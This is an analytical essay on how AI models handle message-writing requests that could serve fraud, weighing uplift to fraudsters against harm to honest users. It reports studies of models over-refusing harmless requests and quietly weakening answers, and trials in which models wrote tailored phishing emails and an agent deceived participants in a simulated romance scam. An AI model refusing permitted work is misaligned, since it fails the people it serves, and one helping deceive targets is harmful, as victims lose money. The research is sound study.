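It makes sense for new information to count for more than insistence, since anyone can insist. But every simulated user was honest, so the experiment didn't test how much the same explanations would have helped a fraudster. Even with honest users, explanations raised GPT-5.4's worst harmfulness score in a conversation from an average of 2.1 out of 5 to 2.7.

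### How steadily models read intent

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested intent inference more directly in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts covering fraud and other harms. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, so a model that responds differently within a set should be reacting to the intent and not to the topic. They also reworded each dual-use prompt four times without changing its meaning.

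Across 20 models, all five wordings got safe answers in 53% of the sets and unsafe answers in 21%. In the remaining 25%, some answers were safe and others unsafe. A fraudster who gets a refusal can reword the request, whereas an honest user may give up. The exact shares are uncertain because another model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders less closely on dual-use prompts than on benign or malicious ones. The prompts were also synthetic and had no earlier conversation.

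A model may be able to recognise a suspicious request and still write the message. When Uppaal and colleagues showed models the same prompts again and asked only what kind of response would be appropriate, some models, notably GPT-5.4, often recommended a limited answer or a refusal for prompts they had earlier answered unsafely. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) describes a similar gap. Eight models refused 52% of requests to carry out some form of misconduct, but 88% when the researchers rephrased them as questions about whether the action was acceptable.

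### Alarming words and harmless parts

A model that relies on wording tends to refuse harmless requests that sound bad, such as a pensioner's question about a scam call she has just had, and to help with harmful requests that sound ordinary.

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, measured both errors with 600 requests that combined alarming or innocent wording with a harmful or harmless result. The 12 open-weight models they tested refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless requests with alarming wording, and answered between 17% and 84% of the harmful requests with innocent wording. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 65% of those harmless requests and answered 18% of those harmful ones, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 9% and answered 84%. They seem to differ more in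 how readily they refuse than in how well they judge. The 12 models are small or old by current standards, but newer ones can still react to wording. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about groups of people in English and none in Swahili.

Harm is hardest to see when a user spreads it over several requests. Someone might ask for a friendly text about a new phone number, then for a message about being locked out of a banking app, and later for a polite reply to a parent who wants to ring first. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they make up the fraud in request A, including a way around the parent's best defence, which is to ring. A model can detect this by rereading the whole conversation at each new request, though only the provider can connect requests made from separate accounts.

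Tuzhykov's detector did worse on conversations than on single messages. It caught 92.7% of the harmful single messages but 87.7% of the harmful conversations, and its false alarms rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. Its weakest categories included showering a target with affection, where it caught 58.8%, and moving a conversation to another platform, where it caught 70.4%. Each of these categories had only a few dozen cases, but the difficulty makes sense because people who are falling in love also do both.

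### Honest people whose messages look like scams

Models misjudge the intent of honest users more often in some languages than in others. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on 170 legitimate emails translated from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of them as phishing in English and an average of 24.1% in the other languages. Grok-3's rate rose from 24.1% to 43.3%, and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%. Tuzhykov found a smaller difference for Ukrainian, with false alarms on 4.3% of harmless messages compared with 1.3% in English, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

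Models aren't always stricter with users who write in a non-standard dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models to prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English. However, the prompts weren't about fraud, and the researchers wrote the dialect themselves.

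A user's circumstances may matter more than the wording of the request. A woman who has left a violent partner may have a new number, need money today, and ask her sister not to tell anybody. Her message would match almost every point in the FTC's description of a scam. If 10% of honest users in her position asked for secrecy, instead of the 1% assumed earlier, such a request would be only four times as common in fraudulent messages as in honest ones. With the same base rate, the probability of fraud would be 0.4%, and a model that used the general figure would overestimate it tenfold. Correcting the estimate would require details of her situation, which she may not want to give and a fraudster could make up.

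## Estimating how much the text would help a fraudster

Refusing a fraudster protects the intended victim only if the fraudster would do worse without the answer. So a model also has to estimate uplift, which is how much its answer would add to a wrongdoer's success or scale beyond what they could achieve by other available means.

Uplift is the difference between the model's text and the fraudster's best alternative, counting the time and money each takes. Somebody planning to send request A's text to strangers could instead copy a similar message from a public warning about the scam, write one in a minute, pay a better writer or ask another model. The uplift can be zero even for a very damaging message, if the fraudster would have sent an equally good one anyway. A model that lets the fraudster send a hundred times as many messages can provide large uplift, even if each message is no more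 persuasive than a template.

This approach comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who call it assessing "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted to know how much risk open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of extra risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They found that most research on misuse had skipped some of these steps.

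A trial can show that people fall for model-written messages without measuring uplift. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California and sent them 268 phishing emails written by models. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link in at least one email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. But nobody received human-written emails for comparison, so an old template might have fooled just as many people.

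### One message for everybody

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) did include the comparisons. The researchers sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its routine awareness training. Some emails had the same text for everybody, and others were tailored to the recipient. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked.

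| | Written by a person | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Same email for everybody | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Tailored to the recipient | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The model's untailored emails did no better than a template. The comparison is rough because the human email was a password-reset message adapted from earlier training, while the model's was an invitation to a survey.

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and a communications professional identical instructions for three emails, then sent the emails to 9,129 employees of an American university. Each email linked to a page that asked for information. The second table gives the share of recipients who entered any.

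| Pretext | Professional | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks about professional development | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| A university office takes bookings for eclipse glasses | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| An unfamiliar colleague offers remote work | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Changing the writer never moved the result by more than 1.7 percentage points, while changing the pretext moved it by up to ten. The researchers had lightly edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency, which may have hidden some of the difference between the writers. But the employees who were taken in also gave reasons that had little to do with the prose. When asked what had influenced them, they rated the internal email address 4.77 out of 5 on average and the urgency 3.43, although only 34 of 463 answered.

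In requests A and B, the user has already chosen the pretext, the payment and the deadline. The model adds the phrasing, which made the least difference in this trial. For request B, a fraudster would also need a look-alike address, which the model's text would not provide.

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reported that 30–44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 19–28% for generic phishing emails from online databases. But the researchers had asked the 112 participants about their hobbies, recent purchases and newsletters, and used the answers to personalise emails, so GPT-4's advantage may have come from those details and not from better prose. Emails that people wrote by hand, following rules for making a deceptive email credible and relevant,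 did better than either, at 69–79%.

Most of this evidence concerns email, but request A is for a text message. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) compared texts by GPT-4 with texts by people. However, the targets in its pilot knew they were ranking messages, whereas a parent would get one unexpectedly.

### Research on the target

A model starts to help a fraudster when it tailors the message to its target. Czybik and colleagues built a system that needed only an employee's email address. It searched the web for the address, had a model condense the first five results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email to match. The tailored emails had a 10.0% click rate, almost three times that of the untailored ones.

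The gain from tailoring was probably smaller than that, because the two groups weren't alike. Most people who got an untailored email had no public information online. Among those who did have some, untailored emails got click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the writer and how much information there was. Those figures come from groups of only about 100 people, but they suggest that employees with an online presence were more likely to click even when the email wasn't tailored.

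The human-written tailored emails did better still, with 24.2% of recipients clicking. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same information as the models. A fraudster with that researcher's skill would get fewer clicks per message by having this system write the emails.

The system makes up for its lower click rate by producing more emails. The researcher needed almost 12 hours for 100 emails and got about two clicks per hour of work. The system prepared about 4,000 emails in 50 hours on one graphics processor, for less than three cents each. At its 10% click rate, that is about eight clicks an hour, without anyone having to write anything. A second processor would double that rate.

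Better models may also have closed some of the gap in quality. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 101 volunteers recruited around universities. GPT-4o researched each target and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The click rate was 54%, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a lightly edited piece of real spam. When people checked and corrected the models' work, the rate was 56%.

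The two results aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that models caught up with experts in two years. The experts' email described one research project broad enough to interest most of the group, while the model wrote to each person about their own work. A formatting accident also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those clicked. Among the other 13 people, about 5 clicked, or 38%. With roughly 25 people in each group, the true rate for the model's emails could be between about 35% and 70%.

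The time saved is easier to establish. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, they spent an average of 23 minutes gathering information and 10 minutes writing the email. The model did both for about four cents, and its profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases.

More detail doesn't always help a fraudster. In the survey of workplace emails by Francia and colleagues, the share of workers who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only their workplace to 43.0% when it also included a coworker and a shared project. Smaller amounts of added detail produced no clear improvement. About a third of the comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant distrusted an email that mentioned lesson plans because the job didn't involve any. The workers knew the emails were simulated,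 so the percentages don't predict how they would respond to real ones.

Even so, the survey suggests that details about the target deserve attention. If the user behind request B asks for text that mentions the clerk's current project and the colleague who runs it, the result helps a fraudster more than a bare instruction to pay. Most of that extra help comes from the user if the user already has those facts, and from the model if it has to find them.

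### Live replies

A finished message can't answer the recipient's questions. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model handles the whole conversation. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection or friendship before steering them into a fake investment.

Twenty-two participants each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed an agenda that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

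Ten of the 22 did so for the model (46%) and four for the person (18%). Participants also rated the model higher on questionnaires about trust and connection, and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. Some had briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all talked themselves out of it.

The difference is striking for such a small trial, though the human partners may have been a weak comparison. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas a working scammer has months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity tool. And participants had to keep talking every day, while real targets can stop whenever they like.

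Still, a model that can hold a conversation offers a different kind of help from a better-worded email, because it does work that a person would otherwise have to do. The researchers mapped one scam operation of about 300 people, 87% of whom only made first contact and built trust. A model that could take over those conversations would replace most of the staff. This hadn't happened at the time of the interviews, partly because, according to insiders, trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

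The researchers also had to add software around the chatbot to summarise earlier days of conversation, delay replies, introduce typing mistakes and restart the conversation after a silence. A fraudster who wanted the same effect would have to build something similar or copy messages back and forth by hand.

For request C, this suggests distinguishing a script from a running conversation. A short scene in which the employee hands over the code is fixed, and a real employee will soon say something that isn't in it. A long list of answers to possible objections covers more of the call. A model that supplies each line during the call covers all of it, and would be especially useful when a login code is about to expire. No trial here involved phone calls, so we can only guess how much any of this would increase a caller's success.

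### Language, time and money

None of these experiments measured how much a model helps a fraudster who writes the victim's language badly, although that may be one of the larger sources of uplift. The human writers in the trials were professionals and researchers, and a fraudster who can't write as well as they do would do worse without a model. Translation software makes up some of the difference in a single message, but it helps less in a long exchange, where the fraudster also has to understand jokes, hesitations and local references quickly enough to answer them. Honest users with limited fluency benefit in the same way, so text that gives a fraudster a lot of help often helps honest users a lot too.

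For most other fraudsters, the model mainly saves time. Heiding and colleagues worked out what that is worth in their 2026 paper. In simplified form, their model is:

expected profit per email = (chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × amount paid) − cost of sending − value of the time spent

They used $136 as the average payment and, in their middle estimate, assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. At a 54% click rate, each email brings in about $1.70. An expert who spends half an hour on each email makes about $3.50 an hour before paying for their own time, not much more than the global average wage of $2.25. An automated system that needs one minute of human attention per email makes about $100 an hour. The click rates are the same, so almost all of the difference comes from the 29 minutes saved on each email.

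Those profits require a lot of targets. The researchers estimated that building such a system would take 260 hours, or about $16,000 at an engineer's wages. To recover that cost and match the global average wage, a fraudster would have to target almost 10,000 people on the researchers' middle estimate, or about 46,000 on their most pessimistic one.

Someone who asks a chatbot for one email is far below that scale. The model saves them perhaps ten minutes of writing, about as much as it saves a student who makes request A. The savings become important when the same account asks for hundreds of versions, or when a program sends the requests.

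### From a click to a payment

The weakest number in that calculation is the chance that a click leads to a payment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. At $136 a payment, a click is worth between 82 cents and $10.74. They also left out the time a fraudster spends turning the click into money, and acknowledge that this omission probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

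An email that doubles the clicks won't necessarily double the stolen passwords, because many people stop after clicking. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 1,052 employees clicked but only 463 entered any information. The proportion varied with the pretext. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email entered something, compared with under a quarter for the job offer.

Twice as many stolen passwords won't necessarily bring in twice as much money. If Florêncio and Herley are right that recruiting money mules is the bottleneck, a fraudster who already has more passwords than mules gains nothing from better emails. Measuring clicks would then overstate how much the text helps, possibly by a lot.

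With the messages in requests A and B, a fraudster would ask for the payment directly and wouldn't need to steal a password. But sending £800 is a bigger decision than opening a link, so the parent has more reason to ring first. For ethical reasons, none of the trials involved asking people for money, so their click rates could overstate or understate how often these frauds would succeed.

Comparing rates between trials is also risky. The 54% in the 2026 trial came from volunteers who had told the researchers what they worked on and expected what they thought would be targeted marketing emails. The 10% at the German university came from employees who had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. In both university trials, the emails also bypassed the spam filters. Differences within a trial are better evidence of uplift than any single percentage.

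### Text that anyone can find

People often argue that a model can't add to the danger by producing text that is already on the internet, and for request A this is nearly right. The scam is old, warnings about it describe what the messages contain, and the user's own request already includes the essential parts. The trials of untailored emails also support the argument.

Checking whether similar text is already public works less well for fraud in general, because fraudsters mostly want labour from a model. A published formula for the volume of a sphere is as good as the model's answer, but a published phishing email has the wrong name, employer and pretext, and somebody has to change them. That takes a few minutes for one target and weeks for several thousand. The existence of a template is therefore weak evidence that a model would add little by writing a thousand tailored messages.

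Published text also becomes less useful once email filters recognize it. When the researchers in the 2026 trial copied real spam for their comparison group, email programs sometimes blocked it, and they had to keep editing until it got through. Heiding and Lermen point out that filters that look for known wording become less effective when every email is new. A person can also write something new, and the German university's filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. But a model can rewrite the email for every recipient.

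The time and skill a fraudster would need to get something equally useful without the model are a better test than whether the text exists somewhere. One ordinary message would take a minute or two and hardly any skill, but the fraudster might have to hire another employee to write a week of attentive replies in a second language.

### Models that anyone can download

A related argument is that refusal achieves nothing as long as open-weight models will write the same messages. Czybik and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They ran their campaign on open-weight models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters and fitted on a single graphics processor. No provider could have refused those requests or closed the account, yet the emails got more than twice as many clicks as a human-written template.

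But even there, closed models helped. The smaller open-weight models had trouble producing well-structured emails, so the researchers first trained one on examples written by GPT-4o. In a small side test, ChatGPT also produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did. Open-weight models have improved since, so this advantage has probably shrunk. While it lasts, a fraudster who has to switch to a weaker model gets somewhat worse output.

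Switching also takes effort, and not everyone does it. All 34 scam insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT, most of them through software that hid their location, although they could have downloaded a model instead. ChatGPT evidently had some advantage for them, though it may just have been easier to use rather than better.

The argument that a fraudster could get the text elsewhere is weaker still when it refers to other companies' closed models. If each provider helps because its competitors would, then all of them help, and each can truthfully say that its own refusal would have made no difference. But they could make fraud harder if they all refused. Open-weight models are different because developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

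Open-weight models limit what refusal can achieve, and the limit varies with the request. A fraudster who is refused request A can type the text by hand faster than they could download a model. One who wants an agent to hold fifty conversations at once needs hardware, some engineering skill and a model good enough to keep people talking, so a refusal might prevent that for a while.

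## What refusals cost honest users

A refusal delays a fraudster by a minute or two. It delays a student who sends the same request by at least as long, and some honest users lose much more. Over-refusal means refusing a request the model should have met, or giving weaker help with it. The harm depends on what the person wanted the text for and how well they can manage without help.

### The lost task and the lost time

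When a model refuses to help, a fluent student can write to a parent unaided. A woman who has left a violent partner can also write her own message, but this is a much worse option for her because she may be frightened, typing on a borrowed phone, and unsure how to ask her sister for money without alarming her.

People writing in a second language may ask a model for help because an oddly worded message about money looks like a scam. If the model declines, they send their own clumsy version, and a careful parent or accounts clerk has good reason to distrust it.

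A small supplier chasing a late payment has to mention money and a deadline, because those are the point of the message. A single refusal is a nuisance, but refusals become a business problem if the supplier's invoicing software uses a model to draft all its reminders, since the software may not detect that a reminder never went out.

Refusals probably do the most harm to someone who has received a suspicious message and wants to know what it is. If the model refuses because the text she pasted in is alarming, she gets no warning not to pay and could lose the whole sum the fraudster is asking for. Novelists and teachers lose less, though a lesson on scam calls is of little use if the example caller is unconvincing.

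Repeating a refused request doesn't reliably help. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put thousands of test prompts to six models, then repeated the refused ones four more times, excluding those in the harmful sets. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of the repeated prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals. A looser count raised that to 22% to 35%, but on either count a first refusal was usually stable. The user therefore has to guess what caused the refusal and reword the request, which is harder for someone who has little practice and an urgent problem, such as rent that is due.

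### The implied accusation

A refusal can also read as an accusation. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and classified the reasons the models gave for refusing. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, calling the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. They cited the provider's rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%, and gave no reason in the other 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

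Giving an ethical reason for a refusal is reasonable when somebody has asked for help with a crime. The student hasn't, and already feels awkward about asking a parent for £800, so a short lecture on deceiving one's family would be insulting. Li and colleagues used only harmful prompts, though, and didn't ask users how the refusals made them feel. Models may word refusals more gently when a request is ambiguous.

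### Silent weakening

Sometimes the model writes the message but weakens it. Suppose it leaves the deadline out of the email in request B and asks accounts to look at the invoice when convenient. A busy executive might send the email without noticing, and the supplier might then stop deliveries. If the model had openly refused, the executive would have lost two minutes.

Counts of refusals can miss answers that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count such answers as refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, counting hedged answers as well as outright refusals raised the refusal rate by 18 percentage points on benign prompts, compared with 13.5 on dual-use ones.

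When a model weakens what it writes, the change is probably harder to detect in a message than in a biology answer. A missing step in a laboratory procedure is visible, but a payment reminder can be complete and polite and still be too soft to work.

### A less careful tool

Users refused by one model can try another. The second may have weaker safeguards or looser privacy terms, and the user may paste in a landlord's name, a bank reference and an account of a family quarrel. The first provider also loses the chance to help in other ways, such as suggesting that a student also ring their parent. Most refusal studies don't follow users after the model's answer, so they can't show how many switch.

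### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers have been testing for over-refusal since at least 2023, when XSTest appeared. It has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) called XSTest too easy because good models already answered nearly all of its prompts.

Cui and colleagues used language models to build a much larger set of 80,000 prompts in ten categories. They had one model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal, then kept those that at least two of three other models judged safe. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models did better, so the researchers also selected roughly 1,000 hard prompts that at least three leading models had rejected.

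Jordan ran these tests on more recent models in August 2026, along with FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused in its own words.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
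| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The figures for Opus 5 understate how often prompts went unanswered, because a separate classifier run by Anthropic stopped many of them before or during the model's answer. It blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench hard set and 13.0% of FalseReject, bringing the totals to 23.6% and 28.7%. Training the model to judge intent better wouldn't prevent these blocks. The other five models had few blocks or none.

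XSTest no longer separates these models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that any fixed set of questions eventually has this problem. The harder sets do separate them, but their percentages don't measure how often ordinary users are refused. For example, researchers chose the OR-Bench hard prompts because models had refused them.

Progress has also been uneven. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that newer Llama and Qwen models refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors when given a demographic persona, while Google's newer Gemma 2 models refused more. The subject of a request matters at least as much as the age of the model. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, which researchers wrote as legitimate biology requests, and two other models also refused more than half.

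*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant figures for fraud. It pairs 500 harmful prompts with 500 harmless ones on similar topics, and reports a separate refusal rate for criminal and financial topics, which include fraud, privacy and scams. Five open-weight models refused between 1.1% and 6.9% of the harmless prompts in that group. These low rates are weak evidence about requests A and B, and weaker evidence about C, because the models date from 2024 and the harmless prompts ask for things like the history of a famous robbery rather than a message to send.

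### Does less over-refusal mean more harm?

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between how often a model rejects harmful prompts and how often it rejects harmless ones. This suggests that as models get safer, over-refusal rises at a nearly constant rate.

Later results are more encouraging. *Fortress*, Scale AI's public leaderboard for Knight and colleagues' test, scores each model out of 100 for over-refusal and for risk, which measures how much harmful content its answers contain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.1 for over-refusal and 13.0 for risk. Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, scored 5.2 and 18.1. Anthropic cut over-refusal by three quarters, but the risk score rose by five points. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the extra harmful answers contained, but it is far better than the trade-off in some other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example,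 scored 3.2 for over-refusal and 53.9 for risk.

### Security staff

Security trainers are among the people most likely to send request C, and models have refused people in related jobs for years. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from defenders in a competition where American student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, and their individual rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

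The models often refused to help with important work. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to an attack, but none about reading system logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Vocabulary can't fully explain these refusals. The highest refusal rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, which means tightening a system's settings and requires little of the language of attack. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals only slightly better than chance from attack words and statements of authorisation, but much better from a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning. The models seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, which is a problem for people whose jobs involve describing attacks.

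The models refused 21.8% of defenders' prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, but only 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and left the tasks unchanged, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves explain part of the gap, though people may also mention permission mainly when a task looks dubious. On this evidence, a trainer who explains what request C is for could make a refusal more likely.

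The exact rates are doubtful. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, and in a sample of 200 responses this method marked 50% as refusals, while human readers marked 35%. All three models also date from 2024. But the problem persists, since Claude Opus 5.5 helped with barely half of the safe requests in Saebo and colleagues' hacking tasks.

### Blind refusal

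In all of these tests, the model should help because the request is harmless. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines harder cases, in which people want help breaking a rule and have a good reason for doing so.

They had a model write 1,290 requests, each from a user describing a situation and asking how to get round a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, families, employers, landlords and creditors. In most cases the rule had one of four defects:

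- The authority had no right to make it, as with a curfew imposed by a military junta.
- The rule was indefensible in itself, such as a workplace ban on wearing red.
- The authority applied it unfairly, for instance to something the user did before the rule existed.
- The rule was sound, but the user's situation justified an exception, such as using an alarmed emergency exit to get a wheelchair user out during a fire drill.

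The remaining requests were controls, in which the rule was fair and the model should refuse. Automated checks removed cases where the injustice was debatable or where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to decline. Two reviewers then approved 98% of a sample of 200 cases.

Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, without a system prompt. GPT-5.4 classified each response as advice the user could act on, an outright refusal, or a deflection, which offered sympathy or alternatives but not what the user had asked for. Human reviewers agreed closely with these classifications.

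The models helped with 24.6% of the 19,430 requests about defective rules and refused or deflected the other 75.4%. They helped with 4.2% of the controls, so they distinguished bad rules from good ones, but only slightly. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the user needed an exception to a sound rule (22.7%).

The GPT-5.4 versions helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about defective rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58.0%. Grok 4 also helped with a third of the controls, so it was more permissive than the other models but not obviously better at judging rules. Pattison and colleagues thought the Gemini and Claude models engaged best with whether a rule was legitimate.

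GPT-5.4 judged that in 56.5% of these refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved to be followed and still didn't help, so failing to see the problem with the rule doesn't explain most of them. The true figure is probably below 56.5%, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with this consideration too often.

A refusal here doesn't always leave the user worse off. The study was designed so that users asked for help breaking the rule, not drafting a complaint, so a response explaining how to appeal counted as a deflection. That response is useless if no appeal exists, but if one does, it may be better advice than what the user asked for.

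### How far this carries over to messages about money

The 75.4% is not an estimate for requests A and B, because asking a parent for rent and telling the accounts department to pay a genuine invoice break no rules.

It comes closer when an honest sender wants to skip a procedure. Suppose the second person who approves payments is in hospital, a supplier will stop deliveries tonight, and the finance director wants an email telling the clerk to pay on one signature. This is a request for an exception to a sound rule, and models helped least with requests of that kind. A fraudster would ask for the same email, so Pattison and colleagues would probably have flagged the request as dual-use, as they did when a helpful answer required dangerous knowledge, including knowledge useful for fraud.

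The flag covered 57.4% of the requests about defective rules. Models helped with about 40% of the unflagged requests, and the overall rate implies that they helped with about 13% of the flagged ones. The difference in how often they helped with defective and fair rules shrank from 33.3 percentage points without the flag to 9.2 with it. So the user's reasons made less difference to whether models helped when the answer looked dangerous. That may be appropriate for the finance director's email, since companies require a second signature largely to stop this kind of fraud.

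Explaining the broken phone and the rent may help the student, as explanations helped the honest users that Zheng and colleagues simulated. But a model can take in a good reason and still refuse, and this is the result that applies best to the student's case.

### If the user could have written it anyway

A fluent adult who sends request A loses little when a model declines to write three sentences.

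But if the student can write the message in a minute, so can the fraudster, and the refusal does almost nothing to protect the parent. It is inconsistent to excuse a refusal because the text is trivial and also defend it because the text is dangerous. When people write in a second language, a model's help makes a large difference to both honest users and fraudsters.

Benchmarks don't always judge harmful answers and refusals by the same standard. Knight and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it adds something beyond what is easily available elsewhere, which is a sensible test. But they count every refusal of a harmless prompt in full, even when the user could easily find the answer elsewhere. Linder and colleagues' framework for hacking requests comes closer to balance. It weighs the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests against the contribution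 to an attack and its risk.

A refusal takes only roughly the same amount of time from honest users and fraudsters, and either group can lose more. If a model refuses to write a generic text, a fraudster can spend ten minutes writing one and send it to 1,000 people, which works out to 0.6 seconds per message. The student spends the same ten minutes on a message to one parent, so the honest user loses more time per message sent. Refusing to write a thousand tailored messages hinders fraudsters more, because few honest people need them and a fraudster would have to write each one.

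Some of the harms of refusing fall almost entirely on honest users. A fraudster won't be hurt by an implied accusation, and will probably notice a weakened message when people stop replying. The clearest case is refusing to tell someone whether a message is a scam. The answer could save her from a large loss, but it gives almost nothing to a fraudster, who already knows what the message is for.

Saving time also has different consequences for the two users. The student gains a minute, but the fraudster may use that minute to take £800 from a parent. Neither the benefit to honest users nor the help to fraudsters is well measured. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it is difficult to measure systematically how useful models are to fraudsters, partly because fraud is often deliberately concealed. The benefit to honest users is no clearer, because the over-refusal tests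 measure how often models refuse, not what the refused person lost.

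## Weighing harm against benefit across everyone who asks

A model's answer to request A is effectively a policy for everyone who sends it in the same words and context, as in the 1,000-sender exercise Askell and colleagues suggest. The model can write the message for all of them or for none.

A model that helped at random half the time would deliver half the benefit and half the harm. Always helping would be better than this if the benefit outweighs the harm, and never helping would be better if the harm is greater. Fraudsters could also keep asking until they got the text.

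### The break-even rule

Let p be the base rate of fraud among the senders. Let B be the average benefit to an honest sender of getting an answer instead of a refusal. Let H be the average extra harm that a fraudulent sender does because of the answer. Then:

average effect of helping one sender = (1 − p)B − pH

Helping is better than refusing when (1 − p)B exceeds pH. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + H), so the model should help as long as:

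p < B / (B + H)

Suppose, for illustration, that the text saves each honest requester a few minutes and some embarrassment, a benefit (B) worth $5. If one fraudster in ten uses it to take an extra $950 from somebody, the average harm per fraudster (H) is $95. The threshold, B/(B + H), is then 5/100, so helping does more harm than good if fraudsters make up more than 5% of the people asking.

If 20 of 1,000 senders are fraudsters, the 980 honest ones gain $4,900 and the victims lose an extra $1,900, so the model should help. If 100 are fraudsters, the honest senders gain $4,500 and the victims lose an extra $9,500, so the model should refuse, even though 90% of senders are honest.

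If half the fraudsters would get an equally good text elsewhere, H falls to $47.50 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. If half the honest senders could also get the text elsewhere just as easily, B halves too and the threshold returns to 5%.

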